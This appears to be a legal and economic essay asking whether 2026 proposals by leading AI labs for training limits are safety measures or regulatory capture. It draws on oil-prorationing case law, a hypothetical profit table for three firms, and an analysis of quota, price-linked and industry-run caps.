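|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 40 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| A | Yes | 44 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| B | No | 25 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 27 | 11 | 3 | 13 |
| C | No | 10 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| C | Yes | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The ban raises A's profit by $19 billion. A saves $16 billion on training and earns $3 billion in extra margin from customers who would have moved to C. B gains $13 billion in much the same way. C loses less money, but its investors were paying for a chance to catch up, which the ban removes. Buyers spend $75 billion either way, but they would have had better models without the ban.

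Most of the gain comes from ending an expensive race. A could not have got this gain by stopping alone, because B would have kept training and taken A's customers. So whether A cares about safety, money or both, it has a reason to want a rule that binds everyone, just as oil producers had a reason to want a state order.

### When a limit would hurt them

The ban helps A and B because Congress set it below the amount of computing used to train the models they already sell. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations and A's best model had used exactly that many, C could train up to the limit and match A, while A could not move ahead. Price competition might then cut A's sales to $28 billion and its running costs to $14 billion. If A had signed contracts it could not cancel to buy $12 billion of chips, its profit would be $2 billion, compared with $5 billion if there were no limit.

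Foreign rivals could do similar damage. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A free model of that quality would push prices down however strictly Washington limited American training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the problem in September, writing that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

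Investors may not expect restraint to cost the leaders much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading the day it announced a delay to its next model. But nobody knows how the shares would have moved without the announcement, and Justice Butler's inference from the falling oil price in *Champlin* had the same flaw.

### What the labs asked for in 2026

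In June Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different institution, modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Developers would share new models with the AI body 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Two weeks later, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if that became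 necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

The requests became more urgent in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei the same day.

Two phrases in the essay would interest a judge looking for a commercial purpose. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Oil operators asked Washington for similar help in 1929, when they wanted to limit output together but feared the antitrust laws. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a developer who cared only about safety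 would also need permission to coordinate and would worry about losing customers to a less careful rival.

Later that month President Trump and the companies' leaders signed a voluntary accord instead of a law. It included independent audits, and Trump planned a 10-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

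On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better AI models. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that he also suggested letting the government stop a training run or keep a model off the market. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote.

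OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as adding that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases". A limit that rises for that reason looks like a safety measure, but OpenAI gave no starting figure. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

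Neither company wanted a general halt. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI thought it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, draws a comparison with drug companies that design an approval process for generic drugs so costly that no generic can enter the market.

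David Sacks, the White House AI adviser until March and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, repeatedly argued that restrictions on AI would protect the leading firms. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were worried, and to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin 2026) reports that he thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks objected that risk assessments and audits were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), it would take about 0.1 percent of revenue at a firm with $40 billion in annual sales, but 25 percent at one with $200 million.

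Sacks's argument depends on where the threshold is. In October he attacked a draft bill that he called "Anthropic-written" because it treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. That threshold is about a hundredth of the computation behind the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. His point about cost was fair at 10²⁵, but there can also be a safety reason for a low threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and customise.

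Other critics, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, feared that concentrated control would empower a small group of gatekeepers, according to Axios. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

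Amodei denied putting profit first. He wrote that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture, and that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Lawfare noted that he has also repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

Amodei's position on liability is better evidence of his motives than his own description of them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company writing a law purely for its own benefit would surely have asked for protection from lawsuits and from differing state rules.

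Anthropic also restrained itself to some extent. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps involved some sacrifice, but 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The gap is weak evidence of capture. It may show that Anthropic accepts only small sacrifices, but a sincere developer would also choose a short wait while its rivals had none.

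### Four hypothetical limits

The five questions that help separate a conservation limit from a price limit in oil also work for AI, with tests of models in place of tests of reservoirs. The table applies the questions to four hypothetical limits. "Stricter review" means the intermediate test a court would probably use if it decided that the First Amendment gave training some protection.

| | Ban above a threshold without an accepted safety case | Industry quota divided by market share | Cap that loosens when AI prices rise | Limit written and policed by the largest labs |
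|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the number | Tests of what large models can do, if the agency has run them | Last year's sales | The price of AI services | The members' own judgement |
| What it covers | Runs above the threshold | The industry's total computation | Every large run | Members and their rivals |
| Who escapes | Developers whose safety case the agency accepts | Largely, firms with big sales | Nobody by name | Anyone the members exempt |
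| What makes it change | New safety evidence | Sales | Prices | The members' votes |
| Would a narrower rule do? | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an agency set the limit |
| Lenient review | Upheld | Probably upheld if Congress enacted it | Upheld only if the statute allows a price aim | Struck down unless an agency has the final say |
| Stricter review | Probably upheld with good evidence | Probably struck down | Struck down as a safety measure | Very probably struck down |

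A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed a bill with a similar requirement. Roll Call reports that firms would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. A court applying stricter review would want evidence that models above the threshold are more dangerous and that a check before release would come too late. It would probably also want deadlines for the agency's decision.

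The agency could still apply the safety-case rule in a way that protected A and B. If it accepted only safety cases that included tests on an earlier model of nearly the same size, A and B could supply those tests but C could not, however careful it was. The agency could avoid this by accepting tests at several smaller scales, or by running tests itself early in C's training.

### Quotas and prices

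Suppose Congress capped the whole industry at 3 × 10²⁷ training operations a year and divided that by sales:

firm's quota = industry total × (firm's sales ÷ all sales)

Based on sales before the ban, A would get 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, B 1.0 × 10²⁷ and C 0.4 × 10²⁷. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, each of the two leaders could train one, but the challenger could not. A newcomer with no sales would get nothing.

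Oklahoma also divided a total among producers, but it did so to protect correlative rights in a shared pool. AI developers share no pool, and last year's sales don't show whether next year's model will be safe. The best defence of the quota is that a lower total slows the whole field and gives safety research time to catch up, which could justify limiting the total but not dividing it among developers.

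A court using the lenient test might accept the division anyway. In *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the Supreme Court let the city ban pushcart food sellers from the French Quarter while exempting those who had worked there for at least eight years. The city could reasonably think the older carts had become part of the district's charm. Congress might similarly say it did not want to disrupt services people already used. Under stricter review, the government would have to explain why a limit on each dangerous run would not work as well, and it probably could not do so.

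The price-linked cap is the easiest to recognise. Suppose an agency sets the largest lawful training run by this formula, with the price in dollars per million tokens:

cap = 10²⁷ operations × (current price ÷ 10)

A training limit would look like protection for leading AI firms if the agency allowed developers to use 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations when the price is $12, but only 5 × 10²⁶ when competition drives it down to $5. A model does not become more dangerous because competing models are cheaper, so the agency would restrict new supply just when a producer worried about prices would want it to.

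A one-way version would be easier to defend because it would protect only buyers, while the two-way formula also protects sellers. If the cap loosened only when the price went above $100, legislators could say they would accept slightly more risk to keep hospitals and small businesses from losing access.

After *Nebbia*, Congress could openly adopt even the two-way formula to stabilise an industry, but an agency could not adopt it under a statute like the FRONTIER Act, which authorises orders against catastrophic risk. The Texas Railroad Commission lost in 1931 and again in October 1932 partly because it pursued a market aim that its statute did not allow. Under stricter review, the safety argument would fail, so the government would have to defend the formula as economic policy.

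### A committee of the largest labs

The limit written and policed by leading labs resembles the arrangement in *Champlin*, where producers paid the umpires and sat on committees that helped run the system. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted findings that also help explain why the arrangement survived. The great majority of producers in each field contributed in proportion to their output. The legislature had met twice since the practice began and had not forbidden it. The umpires and committee members worked as agents of the Corporation Commission, which made the orders itself. Champlin also failed to show that any committee of its competitors had drawn up the orders.

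So *Champlin* gives some support to letting an industry pay for and help with enforcement, but not to letting it set the limit. Texas operators often drew up their own prorationing plans, but they still had to ask the Railroad Commission to adopt them. A committee of only the largest labs would also lack the broad participation that Oklahoma had, because it would exclude challengers like C.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let large coal producers and the miners' representatives set binding hours and wages for the rest of the industry. It did so because the law gave power to "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved, rejected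 or changed them.

The labs' limit would therefore probably fail even if the court reviewed its economic effects leniently. Congress could fix the main defect by having a federal agency hold a hearing, check the evidence and make the final decision. Under stricter review, the limit might still fail if the agency routinely approved whatever the labs sent it.

Hassabis's proposal falls between the two. The labs would fund the body he proposes, but SiliconANGLE reports that a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives" would lead it and the federal government would oversee it. Private companies would supply most of the hardware and technical talent, so the board would need its own experts to check their work. Sacks, who accused the labs in September of wanting a cartel, had said in July that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation,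 according to Fortune (2026).

The courts have not fully settled how much power even FINRA may have. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm from the industry before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI body that ordered a developer to stop training would face the same objection if the government could review the order only after it took effect.

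### Whether mixed motives should matter if the danger is real

The defence in *MacMillan* argued that an order which fairly prevents waste should stand whatever the commissioners wanted. The argument is stronger for AI if the danger is as serious as the labs fear, because striking down a useful training limit could let a dangerous model kill people, while striking down a useful oil order loses some oil. If A's limit would prevent those deaths, its $19 billion profit is a poor reason to reject it.

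Firms with a stake in a limit also know the most about the technology. Excluding them would shut out many of the people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. A firm that profits from a limit also has less reason to break it. Indebted owners in East Texas, who were burdened by the oil limits, often broke them.

One argument for considering firms' motives is that the firms that hold most of the evidence also stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from the agency's decision. A has a reason to exaggerate the danger of C's training run, and C has a reason to play it down. Motives also affect how long a limit lasts, because firms that profit from it will be slow to tell the agency that the danger has passed.

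Both arguments are right about different decisions. A profit motive should not defeat a limit that independent evidence supports, and federal courts already accept that an official may have unstated reasons alongside an honest stated one. But a profit motive is a good reason to check who chose the threshold, whose models are not covered and what would end the limit, especially when the firms that would profit supplied the evidence.

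Congress could also take away much of the profit that the leading firms would make from a ban. In the invented example, a charge equal to the training costs that the ban saves would take $16 billion from A and $12 billion from B, leaving them gains of $3 billion and $1 billion. Congress could go further and require the models they already sell to pass the same safety test as C's new one. The ban would be just as strict, but the leaders would gain far less by asking for it.
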